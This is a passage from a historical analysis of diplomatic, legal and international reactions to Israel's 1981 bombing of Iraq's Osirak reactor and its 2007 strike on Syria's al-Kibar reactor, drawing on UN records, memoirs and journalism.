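After the vote, Kirkpatrick narrowed what the United States had agreed to. She told the UN Security Council that the question of redress had to be understood "in the full legal context of the relationship that exists in the region". That wording left Washington free to weigh Iraq's long hostility to Israel against Iraq's claim for damages. Hammadi said his government was not satisfied and blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions. The United States had not needed to cast a veto, because both sides had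 negotiated on the assumption that it would veto sanctions. If Iraq had insisted on them, it would probably have got no resolution.

### The delayed aircraft

Israel had bombed Osirak with American jets that it had agreed to use only for legitimate self-defence. Under the US Arms Export Control Act, a buyer that substantially violates such an agreement loses military sales credits and further deliveries. The president must promptly tell Congress of a possible violation. Haig did so on Reagan's behalf, and the administration held back four F-16s that were about to leave for Israel.

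Holding back the jets was a policy choice that the law did not require, and Reagan could reverse it whenever he liked. Kimmitt (1981), in *Israeli Strike*, a memorandum for the White House written four days after the raid, explained that a suspension was compulsory only once the president or Congress had found a substantial violation, and neither had. The following week Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, told him that he did not have to rule on whether there had been a violation and should treat the matter "as a political rather than a legal question". Allen's advice appears in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, a study of declassified files by the historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz.

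Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to treat Israel. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, urged an end to all aid, according to a former Reagan official whose article the Canadian Institute for Jewish Research reprinted. The official also recalled that Haig privately admired the raid as a show of military power. According to an Israeli record of 10 June in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1981), Haig said he was certain the suspension would end before Begin visited Washington in September. Within three days of the bombing, Israel therefore had reason to expect a short penalty.

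According to Pulcini and Rabinowitz, the administration also softened its line because officials realised that the raid should not have surprised them. American diplomats had warned President Carter's government in 1980 that Israel might attack, but the warnings had not reached Reagan's team.

Reagan was about to release the jets when Israel bombed Beirut on 17 July, and he held them back again. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s* reports that Haig said the review of the Osirak raid was largely complete but that it would be inappropriate to send "that kind of lethal equipment" during the fighting in Lebanon. Reagan lifted the suspension in mid-August, after a ceasefire. By then it covered 14 F-16s and two F-15s, according to the agency's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes*.

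The suspension of aircraft deliveries lasted about ten weeks, but only about the first five were because of Osirak. It was a material penalty, and Israel complained bitterly, but it only delayed the aircraft. Israel had already received 53 of the 75 F-16s it had ordered in 1978.

### The votes in other bodies

Iraq also took its case to the IAEA and the General Assembly, where the United States had no veto.

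| Body and date in 1981 | For–against–abstaining | Measures beyond condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors, 12 June | 29–2–3 | Recommended an end to technical aid for Israel and asked the General Conference to consider suspending its membership rights |
| Security Council, 19 June | 15–0–0 | Called on Israel to accept inspection and said that Iraq was entitled to redress |
| IAEA General Conference, 26 September | 51–8–27 | Stopped technical aid and agreed to consider suspension in 1982 |
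| General Assembly, 13 November | 109–2–34 | Demanded compensation, called for an arms embargo and asked the Council to take enforcement action |

*Consideration of the Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Center* (1981) records that the United States and Canada voted against the Board's resolution and that Australia, Sweden and Switzerland abstained. Blum complained that the Board had condemned Israel without letting it present its case.

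The General Assembly's response was the strongest, though it was not binding. In Resolution 36/27, the Assembly called the raid an "act of aggression", a phrase that the Security Council's text had left out, to Uganda's regret. It demanded that Israel pay compensation for the damage and deaths, and asked the Council to investigate Israel's nuclear activities and other countries' part in them.

Most Western and Latin American governments were among the 34 that abstained. They explained that they condemned the attack but objected to parts of the resolution, according to the US State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a once-secret report from that December. Of the 45 speakers in the Assembly debate, only those from Israel and the United States did not condemn the raid. European Community members had considered voting no, but they abstained after Iraq dropped a phrase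 singling out South Africa and the United States for nuclear collaboration with Israel. Agreement therefore fell between June and November more because governments were reluctant to punish Israel, or to blame Washington, than because they had doubts about condemning the bombing.

On the previous day, the United States and 129 other countries had voted for an Iraqi addition to a routine resolution on the IAEA's work. The addition called on states to refrain from force, "including in particular any armed attack on nuclear installations". Washington was willing to endorse a general rule against bombing nuclear sites, but it opposed penalties for the one government that had openly done so.

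### Israel's place in the agency

Israel came closest to a lasting penalty at the IAEA. Iraq spent the summer of 1981 lobbying to have Israel expelled. Expulsion or suspension needed two-thirds of the votes at the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, so the United States tried to assemble a blocking third. On the eve of the conference, several Latin American delegations it was counting on were close to abstaining.

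European governments offered Iraq a compromise draft that would have stopped technical aid to Israel, increased aid to Iraq and warned that another raid could "call into question the relationship of Israel with the Agency". Iraq flatly rejected it. But many developing countries also disliked expulsion, because they were trying to bring Israel's reactors under inspection and a government outside the agency would be even harder to inspect.

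Iraq scaled back its demand in two steps. It first accepted a draft that would suspend Israel's rights as a member until Israel complied with Resolution 487. Meanwhile the United States warned that it would walk out and reassess its own membership if the conference suspended Israel. Enough wavering countries, in Latin America and elsewhere, changed sides to block the draft. Iraq then settled for a text that only put suspension on the agenda for 1982 if Israel had still not complied.

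The conference stopped technical aid to Israel at once, but that aid had been worth about $145,000 in 1980, a trivial sum for a country with Israel's nuclear expertise. The threat of suspension mattered more because it attached a possible consequence to the call for inspections, which the Council had not done. The State Department thought Israel was unlikely to open its facilities.

In 1981 American officials had also feared a challenge to the Israeli delegation's credentials, the papers that entitle it to sit at a meeting. Such a challenge needed only a simple majority, so a one-third minority could not block it. In September 1982 the conference rejected Israel's credentials. The American delegation left on orders from Washington, and the United States did not resume full participation until February 1983, once Israel's status was clear.

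The dispute was still going on in 1985, when IAEA members considered two rival draft resolutions at their conference, one from Iraq and the other from the five Nordic countries. Iraq's delegate said that Iraq had lived since 1981 under the "standing threat" of another attack on its nuclear facilities. By then Israel had lost a little aid and spent several years defending its seat, but it had not opened Dimona to inspection.

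### Whether Israel paid redress

Iraq never received the redress the Council said it was due, and no record of any Israeli payment has come to light. On the day of the vote, Blum asked what reward a country could claim for "coldly planning the nuclear obliteration of another country". The resolution entitled Iraq to redress but gave it no means of collecting it, and Kirkpatrick's reservation suggested that Washington would not help.

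The Council can do much more when its permanent members agree. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council acted under Chapter VII, created a commission to assess claims, and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. In 1981 it had found Israel responsible for a clear violation, but it took none of those steps.

The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, judged that Israel suffered few long-term consequences. According to its account, which appears in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, whereas Ruys reports only four deaths. Begin's party won the Israeli election three weeks after the raid. Saddam Hussein and other senior Iraqis also thought they had gained from the attack, because it brought Iraq widespread sympathy and left Israel almost alone.

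### The reappraisal after 1991

The discovery of Iraq's covert weapons programme after the Gulf War changed how many people judged the raid. Former US president Bill Clinton, quoted by USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, called it "a really good thing" in retrospect and said it had kept Saddam Hussein from developing nuclear power. Israeli strategic analyst Ephraim Kam said that without the raid, Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon before it invaded Kuwait, and the United States would then probably not have gone to war to drive it out. His colleague Yossi Alpher thought the attack had made the Middle East safer for years. Israel National News reports both analysts' views.

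The programme that inspectors uncovered is good evidence that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb by the late 1980s. Kam's argument also depends on the claim that Osirak would have given Saddam one sooner, and there are technical reasons to doubt this. French officials had told the United States about secret measures that would make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons. One was to irradiate the enriched uranium before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle. It is unclear whether France told Israel about them. The National Security Archive also concludes that Israel exaggerated how much bomb material the reactor could have made.

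Reiter reviewed the older debate and new testimony from Iraqi scientists in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* and reached a similar conclusion. Reiter argues that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium and doubts that destroying it substantially delayed an Iraqi weapon.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used several new Iraqi sources to write a history of Iraq's nuclear programme. She found that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Iraq may have wanted the option of a bomb before 1981, as Blum's questions suggested, but on her account it began a programme to build one only after the raid.

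The same history also partly supports Israel's case. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route, enriching uranium in secret. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, dates this change to the mid-1980s and attributes it to the loss of Osirak and Iraq's failure to replace it. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the attack.

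History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites estimates by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, that within six years of the strike Iraq had 12,000 scientists and technicians working on a weapon, and that it spent about $10 billion on hidden facilities. One man's recollections should count for less than Braut-Hegghammer's wider range of sources. Hamza also said that Iraqi scientists recovered 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium from the rubble. That is about twice the French delivery Eklund described, although the older Soviet reactor at Tuwaitha also used highly enriched fuel. If Hamza was even roughly right, the bombing blocked the plutonium route but left Iraq with the uranium that the three French scientists had considered enough for two weapons.

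Part of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the raid. Those who think it was vindicated imagine Saddam Hussein in 1990 with a working Osirak and a decade's worth of plutonium, which Iraq could have made only by deceiving the inspectors and French technicians at a declared site. The enrichment work, by contrast, took place at sites Iraq had not declared. The war with Iran would have slowed either project, since it strained Iraq's finances and kept European engineers away. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about what Iraq did after the raid is stronger than anyone's evidence about what it would have done otherwise, and it supports the narrower conclusion that the attack destroyed a reactor and gave Iraq's leaders a reason to build a bomb in secret.

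## The 2007 al-Kibar strike and the silence that followed

### How Israel found the reactor

In the 1990s Hafez al-Assad, Syria's president, tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia, but American pressure ended both deals. Syria later secretly built a reactor under his son Bashar, who became president in 2000. David Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), a reconstruction published in *The New Yorker*, is the fullest account of its discovery. Makovsky interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials, many of whom he does not name.

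Late in 2006 Israel began to detect signs of new nuclear work in Syria, where a large, unexplained building was going up in the north-eastern desert. In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, raided the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was out. Othman was in the city for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agents took about three dozen colour photographs of the building's interior from his computer.

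The photographs showed North Korean workers and a reactor with many of the same parts as the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. Only North Korea had built that model in the previous 35 years. A reactor of this type uses graphite to slow its neutrons and can run on natural uranium, so it does not need enriched fuel. The site was 900 yards from the Euphrates, which could supply cooling water, and it had no connection to an electricity grid. The Mossad concluded that the reactor's only purpose was to make a bomb.

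President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to check the Israeli claims, because American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years earlier. The CIA compared the photographs with satellite images, and government and outside experts judged the photographs genuine. According to an unnamed former official cited by Makovsky, a CIA team set up to challenge the finding concluded that if the building was not a nuclear reactor, it was "a fake nuclear reactor".

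The evidence for a weapons programme was less complete than the evidence for the reactor. Syria would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, but nobody had found one, or any work on a warhead. The CIA therefore told Bush that it had high confidence in the reactor but low confidence in a weapons programme. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, later wrote that he had nevertheless told Bush the reactor was part of such a programme, because his analysts could think of no other use for it.

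### What Israel asked of Washington

Israel told Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, about the reactor on 18 April 2007. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, then took the photographs to the White House. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) dates his visit to April, but Elliott Abrams's *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) puts it in mid-May. Abrams was Bush's deputy national security adviser for the Middle East and took notes at the president's meetings about the reactor. He recalls that Dagan's one message was that the reactor had to go away.

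Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. Makovsky reports that when Olmert met Bush in Washington on 19 June, he argued that an American strike would also warn Iran, and said that Israel would act if the United States did not, with or without American support. According to Yaakov Katz, in *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor*, Olmert also discussed publicity with Vice-President Dick Cheney. The Americans would consider whether to claim the strike publicly if they carried it out, and would stay quiet if Israel did. Israel's proposal therefore included American silence before anyone had decided who would attack.

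Two days before Olmert's visit, Bush had heard his advisers debate the matter in the White House residence. Cheney wanted an American strike, which he thought would show that Washington was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. When Bush asked whether anyone agreed, nobody raised a hand. Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, preferred diplomacy. Gates also wanted to stop Israel from attacking, even if that caused a crisis with an ally. Rice feared a war that would draw in Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Israel had fought in 2006. She was also trying to negotiate North Korea's nuclear disarmament and arrange a Middle East peace conference. Abrams wanted Israel to carry out the attack so that it could recover the reputation for strength it had lost in 2006.

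Bush explained his refusal in his memoir, *Decision Points*, quoted in TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* (2010). He wrote that bombing a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". He considered a covert raid too risky. He told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Abrams adds that Bush expected the "low confidence" judgement to leak, which would have exposed him to the charge of repeating the mistake over Iraq.

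Those involved came to disagree about the weight of that judgement. In 2011 the journalist Bob Woodward presented it as a lesson from Iraq that Cheney had failed to learn. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the deliberations, rejected his account as "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011).

### Bush's diplomatic plan

Bush proposed to expose the reactor and make Syria give it up. As Abrams describes the plan, the United States would reveal the evidence at a dramatic session of the IAEA's Board of Governors and demand immediate inspections and a halt to construction. If Syria refused, Washington would go to the UN Security Council, and if the Council did nothing, the United States could in theory still use force. Makovsky adds that an envoy would have delivered an ultimatum to Assad, demanding that he start dismantling the reactor under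 the supervision of the Council's five permanent members.

Israel feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, when an attack could contaminate the Euphrates. Abrams thought that Russia would protect Syria in the Council and that Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, would look for a compromise. He also considered the threat of force empty, because once the reactor was public knowledge, Syria could put a kindergarten next to it. These fears were reasonable, but nobody tested them. Under Bush's plan, Israel's evidence would have gone to the IAEA and the Council before any attack, which is what Japan and Sierra Leone had said Israel should have done in 1981.

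Bush telephoned Olmert with his decision on 13 July. Abrams, who was in the Oval Office, recalls that Olmert answered at once that he could not accept it and that Israel would act. In Bush's memoir, Olmert asks him to bomb the compound and later calls the diplomatic strategy "very disturbing". Abrams disputes Bush's version of the conversation. All the accounts agree that Israel wanted the reactor destroyed, that Bush declined to bomb it and that Olmert rejected diplomacy as the alternative.

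Whether Bush gave permission is less clear. He wrote that Olmert "hadn't asked for a green light and I hadn't given one". An unnamed Israeli general cited by Makovsky said Bush had not given a red light either, and that Olmert took this as a green light. Abrams recalls that Bush calmly acknowledged Israel's right to protect its security, put down the phone and said something like "that guy has guts". Bush then told his staff to drop the diplomatic plans and keep absolutely silent.

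In 1981, Jeane Kirkpatrick based the entire US legal objection to the Osirak raid on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. In 2007, an American president offered Israel a specific peaceful method and Israel refused to try it, but the United States did not publicly object to the al-Kibar strike.

### The plan to let Assad deny it

Olmert and his advisers wanted to destroy the reactor without starting a war. After the Osirak raid, Israel had published a defence of the attack within a day. It had also released reconnaissance photographs and let the pilots give interviews, as the journalist Seymour Hersh recalls in an article excerpted by the Foreign Policy Association. This time the planners thought publicity would push Assad to retaliate.

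According to Makovsky, the Israelis reasoned that Assad, who had breached his duty to declare the reactor to the IAEA, could not protest its destruction without admitting both the breach and a humiliating defeat. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli military thought he might prefer to bury the matter, as long as Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli officials wanted to leave him what they called a "zone of denial". The site's remoteness also helped, because an attack there was unlikely to kill civilians or attract much attention.

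Israel's leaders began by keeping the attack small. The military considered a broad air campaign, a narrow air strike and a ground raid by special forces. It named the two air options "Fat Shkedi" and "Skinny Shkedi" after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi. Olmert's government chose the narrow strike.

Israel also needed secrecy before the strike. Ministers and security chiefs signed pledges of silence, and Olmert briefed several ministers one at a time at his home. Israel told the White House on 1 September that its preparations were almost complete. Makovsky reports, without naming a source, that Israel also informed MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Israel gave neither country the exact time of the attack.

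Ehud Barak, the defence minister, wanted to wait so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. He argued that a careful attack would still be safe soon after the reactor started running, although Israel had said publicly in 1981 that bombing a running reactor would cause lethal fallout. Olmert argued against him at length, and on 5 September the security cabinet voted to strike, with one abstention. According to Abrams, Israel struck then because news of the reactor was about to leak, and Assad could then have moved civilians or nuclear fuel to the site.

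Four F-15s and four F-16s took off just before midnight. They flew north over the Mediterranean and then east along the Syrian-Turkish border, while electronic jamming blinded Syria's air defences. Between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. on 6 September, the pilots reported dropping 17 tons of explosives on the target. Makovsky estimates that the strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen. Olmert called Bush, who was in Australia, and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore".

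After the raid, Israel's government refused to comment, and its military censor let Israeli journalists report only what foreign media had already published. According to Makovsky, who does not name a source, Israel briefed its regional allies, including Egypt and Jordan, and urged their leaders to say nothing in public. Olmert also flew to Moscow to brief Russia. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice, anxious to protect her talks with North Korea, persuaded Bush to honour Israel's request for silence.

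The secrecy was far from perfect. On 19 September Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on Israeli television that he had known of the operation from the start and supported it. On 2 October, after Assad had spoken about the attack himself, the Israeli military admitted that it had hit a military target "deep inside Syria" but still refused to name the target. The plan required only that Assad be able to say nothing important had happened, whether or not the world believed him.

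Syria did not retaliate, and Israeli officials credited the plan, though it is hard to know how much the plan contributed. Richard Weitz's November 2007 survey of reactions, *Israeli Airstrike in Syria*, cites analysts who gave other reasons: Syria was isolated in its region, Russia opposed escalation, and Syria would probably have lost a war.

At the time, some lawyers thought Israel's silence looked like an admission that its legal case was weak. James Green (2007) argued in *An unusual silence* that Israel was trying to avoid scrutiny under international law because it had only a flimsy case and remembered the condemnation of the Osirak raid. The Israeli leaders who spoke openly in 2018 said they had kept quiet because of the risk of war. Chachko concludes from those interviews that the law was hardly the main motive, and notes that the attorney general had helped to draft the cabinet's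 decision. The government may have had both concerns, but there is direct evidence only for the fear of war.

### Syria's changing accounts

Syria was the first to report the incursion, on the day of the strike. AFP's *Israel violates Syrian airspace* (2007) reported that an army spokesman said Israeli planes had entered from the Mediterranean and broken the sound barrier, and that air defences had driven them off. By Syria's account, the planes dropped munitions but caused no injuries or damage. Israeli officials later said that Syria had not launched any air-defence missiles.

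Bashar Ja'afari, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations, took the denial further. According to the Associated Press' *Syria brushes off report that IAF struck targets*, he told reporters that the Israelis could not have found any target because they were "running away". Other officials then contradicted him.

| Date in 2007 | Speaker | What Israel had done | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Army spokesman | Entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions, with no damage | AFP |
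| 12 September | Ja'afari | Shed ammunition and fuel tanks while fleeing Syrian fire | Associated Press |
| By 30 September | Farouq al-Shara, vice-president | Hit an Arab League centre for research on dry lands | Weitz |
| 1 October | President Assad, to the BBC | Bombed an unused military building | Weitz |

The research centre denied that Israel had hit it. President Assad's interview was more important because he now accepted that the bombs had struck a building. He said that Syria had the right to retaliate, but not necessarily "missile for missile and bomb for bomb". About ten days later, Syrian officials took foreign journalists around one of the suspected sites to show that nothing was amiss. By then Assad was claiming that the United States and Israel were keeping quiet to hide an intelligence failure. Ja'afari still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing.

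Syrian officials consistently denied that there was a reactor. Imad Moustapha, the ambassador in Washington, said that Syria had no nuclear programme of any kind. This was untrue, because Syria had a small declared research reactor near Damascus that the IAEA inspected. By 19 October Syrian workers were dismantling the ruins at al-Kibar, which made it harder for inspectors to find out what had stood there.

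### What Syria told the United Nations

Ja'afari wrote to the Secretary-General and the president of the Security Council on 9 September (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, 2007). He complained of an "aggressive Israeli violation of Syrian airspace" and said that the departing aircraft had dropped munitions "without managing to cause any human casualties or material damage". He called this a flagrant defiance of international law and the UN Charter. He warned that if the world kept disregarding such acts, the consequences for international peace might be hard to control.

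He asked only that the UN circulate the letter as an official document. He did not request a meeting, a resolution, an investigation or compensation, and he did not mention a building. Any government that believed the letter would have thought that Israel had crossed a border, dropped bombs in the desert and left.

On 12 September, reporters asked Ja'afari why he had not called for a meeting, and he replied that this was not his job, according to Reuters' *Aim of Israel raid to torpedo peace process Syria* (2007). He said he had informed the Council so that its members could "assume their responsibility". An unnamed Council member told Reuters that if Syria had wanted a reaction, it would have said so in a letter. Jean-Maurice Ripert, the French ambassador and Council president that month, confirmed that all fifteen members had received the letter but had not discussed it at that day's meeting.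 Other unnamed diplomats said this was because Syria had not asked for anything.

After Israeli aircraft bombed a site near Damascus in October 2003, Syria sent a letter requesting "an immediate meeting of the Security Council", according to a United Nations record of the session. Israel described the site as a training camp for Palestinian militants. The Council met the same day. *Speakers in Security Council denounce Israeli attacks in Syria* (UN News, 2003) reports that more than two dozen speakers took part and that many called the raid a violation of international law. In 2007 Ja'afari recalled that the Council had condemned the raid, but it had adopted no resolution, so he was probably thinking of the speeches. Syria had a seat on the Council in 2003 and no longer had one in 2007, but this does not explain why it did not request a meeting in 2007, since any UN member may ask for one.

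Syria's foreign minister, Walid al-Moallem, came closer to a request in his speech at the General Assembly's annual debate. According to UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts*, he said that if the Council and other governments failed to condemn this "act of aggression", they would encourage Israel to continue. But Syria seems never to have asked for a Council meeting to debate a condemnation, where other governments could have asked what Israel had bombed.

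No other government asked for a meeting either, nor did Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. Ban said at a press conference that he did not yet have "any clear information" on the intrusion and that the UN's observers in Syria worked in a different area. ZNetwork, a political website, reproduced his remarks.

### Arab governments and Turkey

Weitz wrote that no Arab government except Syria's had formally commented on the raid, and an Egyptian weekly remarked on the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". This slightly overstates the silence. Arab News' *Israel Hurting Peace Effort, Arab League Says* (2007) reports that on 7 September Amr Moussa, the head of the Arab League, called the Israeli incursions "unacceptable", and that Egypt's foreign ministry said they added to tension in the region. Both were responding to Syria's first account, in which Israel had done no damage, and spoke before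 any newspaper had linked the raid to a reactor.

Even these statements were mild by the League's standards. After the 2003 raid, its council had formally condemned Israel and asked the Security Council to consider the matter under Chapter VII of the Charter, as a United Nations document records. In 2007 Arab governments commented less and less as the reports grew more serious.

There is no record of any Arab leader approving of the raid, even in private, though some Western commentators concluded that Arab governments tacitly supported it. Several of those governments did distrust Syria because of its ties to Iran and its conduct in Lebanon. If Makovsky's unnamed sources are right that Israel asked Egypt and Jordan not to speak, the two governments' later silence shows at most that they were willing to comply.

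Turkey was much more outspoken. On 6 September its foreign ministry supported Syria's protest and said that Turkey took "a harsh view" of the invasion of Syrian airspace. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Turkey Lines Up Alongside Syria to Condemn Israeli Incursions* reports that Turks then found fuel tanks from Israeli aircraft on their side of the border, and that on 10 September Ali Babacan, the foreign minister, with Moallem beside him in Ankara, called the incident "unacceptable" and demanded a quick explanation. Moallem said at the same event that the Israelis had also dropped bombs and fuel tanks on Syria, according to the Associated Press' *Turkey asks for clarification over Israeli fuel tanks*.

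Babacan had complained about both Syria's sovereignty and Turkey's, but Israel responded only about Turkey's. In October Olmert told Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the Turkish prime minister, that "if" Israeli planes had entered Turkish airspace, Israel had meant no disrespect to Turkish sovereignty. The Media Line's *Olmert Apologizes to Turks "If" Israel Violated Airspace in Syria Raid* explains that he said "if" because Israel still had not admitted bombing a nuclear site. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Turkey's president, Abdullah Gul, told an Israeli newspaper that the apology had come late but the matter was closed. Turkey also had a diplomatic role to protect because Erdogan had been carrying messages between Olmert and Assad since the spring. The indirect peace talks he arranged began in February 2008.

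### The United States and Europe

American officials confirmed on 11 September that Israel had carried out an air strike, but they refused to judge it. Zalmay Khalilzad, the ambassador to the UN, said the next day that he had nothing to say on whether the strike was an act of aggression or a breach of the Charter. At a press conference on 17 October, Bush would not say whether North Korea had been involved. Gates said only that it would be a concern if Syria were seeking weapons of mass destruction.

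The people who refused to comment knew the facts and were following Bush's order. Bush privately approved of the strike. Abrams heard his admiring remark about Olmert, and Bush wrote that the strike restored the confidence in Israel he had lost during the 2006 war in Lebanon. Both accounts come from named participants, which makes them much better evidence than the reports about Arab leaders. But Bush's opinion became public only years later, so in 2007 other governments had no statement of it to respond to.

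In 1981 European governments had been among the most careful critics of Israel's legal argument. Weitz records no European government's position on the al-Kibar raid, although Moallem had shown European diplomats photographs to convince them that Israel had hit nothing. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, did warn of war shortly after the strike, but over Iran's nuclear programme. Ripert dealt with Syria's letter as a matter of procedure. The Council he chaired was busy that September, with 15 meetings, including one at summit level (Ripert, 2007, *Letter dated 12 November 2007 from the Permanent Representative of France*). If Israel did inform MI6, then Britain knew more than most countries and still said nothing, though its silence would not show that it approved.

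### Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Syria's most powerful friend, appears to have advised restraint. Weitz cites a news report that Alexander Sultanov, a deputy foreign minister, urged Syria to go no further than a letter of protest to the UN. If the report is right, Russia preferred to keep the matter small, although as a permanent member of the Security Council it could have forced other governments to take a position. That would help to explain why Syria asked for no meeting. An unnamed Israeli official claimed that Russian ships had disrupted Israeli television broadcasts as a punishment, but there is no better evidence for this.

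Weitz could find no public Chinese position on the raid. According to press reports, China postponed a round of the six-party talks it hosted on North Korea's nuclear programme because it feared the United States would use them to confront North Korea over Syria. Japan, Russia and South Korea also avoided challenging North Korea in public. South Korea's chief negotiator said there was nothing more to discuss because the North Koreans had now promised not to spread nuclear technology.

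Iran, Syria's closest ally, issued no formal statement. The speaker of its parliament told reporters in Geneva on 9 October that the "violation of the airspace of Syria" was not a signal to Iran, because Israel could have no illusion that it could attack Iran.

North Korea protested loudly, and by 11 September its foreign ministry had called the intrusion "a very dangerous provocation" and offered the Syrian people full support. Many observers wondered why a distant country cared so much, and some guessed that Israel had killed North Koreans. North Korea did have a stake in the site, but the statement was poor evidence of it. Weitz notes that North Korea's state media had condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria in which nobody died. A spokesman later dismissed the reports of nuclear cooperation as "a clumsy plot" to wreck the six-party talks.

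Syria and North Korea both protested within days of the strike, but they complained about the violation of Syrian airspace and did not mention a reactor. At a United States Institute of Peace panel in July 2008, the journalist Robin Wright suggested that the two countries had not protested because they feared publicity about their nuclear activities. Although they did protest, that fear may have shaped what they said.

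### The IAEA

In 1981 Sigvard Eklund had told the Security Council that Israel had attacked the safeguards system itself. ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in 2007, could not say that as easily, because Syria had never declared al-Kibar to the agency. The IAEA's spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said the agency had "no information about any undeclared nuclear facility in Syria". She added that it was in contact with the Syrian authorities and expected any country with relevant information to provide it. Weitz dates the statement to 15 September, but he also cites a 15 October Reuters report on the agency's inquiry, so October is probably the right month.

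Fleming did not mention the bombing, but her remark about sharing information implied criticism of Israel and the United States, which had held the photographs for months. ElBaradei was more direct in a CNN interview at the end of October, objecting to governments that bomb first and ask questions afterwards.

### How much governments knew

For the first month, outsiders had good reason to be unsure what Israel had hit. Newspapers variously suggested that the target was a shipment of Iranian weapons for Hezbollah, chemical warheads or a store of North Korean nuclear material, or that the raid was a rehearsal for an attack on Iran. *Did Israel Strike a Syrian Nuclear Facility?* (2007), a post by an arms-control expert on the blog Arms Control Wonk, answered "No" and found no reason to believe that the target was a nuclear weapons facility.

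*The New York Times* reported on 14 October that Israel had destroyed a partly built reactor. On 23 October the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published satellite images of a building beside the Euphrates that resembled the one at Yongbyon. One of the experts who saw the images still found them inconclusive, but after that date any government following the news knew that Israel had probably bombed a reactor. Ignorance may explain much of the silence in September, but it explains less of the silence that winter, when governments had a credible report of a second Israeli attack on a reactor and still did not take the matter to the Council.

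Pressure from within the US government ended its silence about the strike. Members of the congressional intelligence committees were angry that Bush had not briefed them, and officials were arguing over whether to expose North Korea. As a Syrian attack became less likely, Bush asked Olmert for permission to tell some members of Congress what had happened. Olmert agreed, and in April 2008 American intelligence officials briefed Congress on the reactor.

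## What happened once the Syrian reactor was public knowledge

### The American briefing of April 2008

American officials briefed Congress on 24 April 2008 and spoke anonymously to reporters the same day. They said Israel had destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building, with North Korean help, to produce plutonium. With the risk of Syrian retaliation fading, the Bush administration hoped disclosure would make North Korea more candid about its nuclear dealings and persuade other governments to press Syria and Iran harder.

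The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows that the case rested mainly on the photographs that the CIA had checked against satellite images in 2007 by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls. One photograph showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it. Another showed tubes for control rods and fuel in the top of the vessel, arranged much as at Yongbyon. Syria later added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to the North Korean one. Pipes ran up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, but the site had no turbines or irrigation pipes to suggest another use for the water.

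The pipeline and pump house looked complete by early August 2007. Analysts could see nothing left to build and assumed that Syria could start the reactor at any time, although it would probably have needed weeks or months of testing first. On 10 October, five weeks after the strike, Syria blew up what remained of the building. Officials thought Syria wanted to destroy the evidence, but the explosion exposed concrete rooms that matched the analysts' model of a reactor.

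The officials confirmed the confidence levels Bush had received in 2007, high for the reactor and low for a weapons programme, and said the low rating had not changed. One official explained that "low" described how little direct evidence they had, but that they still believed the conclusion. Before the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor, but later events raised that confidence.

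Reporters quickly found gaps in the officials' account. Yongbyon had a reprocessing plant next to it, and one reporter asked where Syria's was. An official replied that there was none in the region of al-Kibar, and conceded that the project "makes no sense without that". Reporters also asked where Syria would have got its uranium, but the officials had nothing they could share. Crail noted in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, published in Arms Control Today, that Syria's known fuel-making work had never gone beyond laboratory scale. Without a source of fuel, it was unclear when the reactor could have started running.

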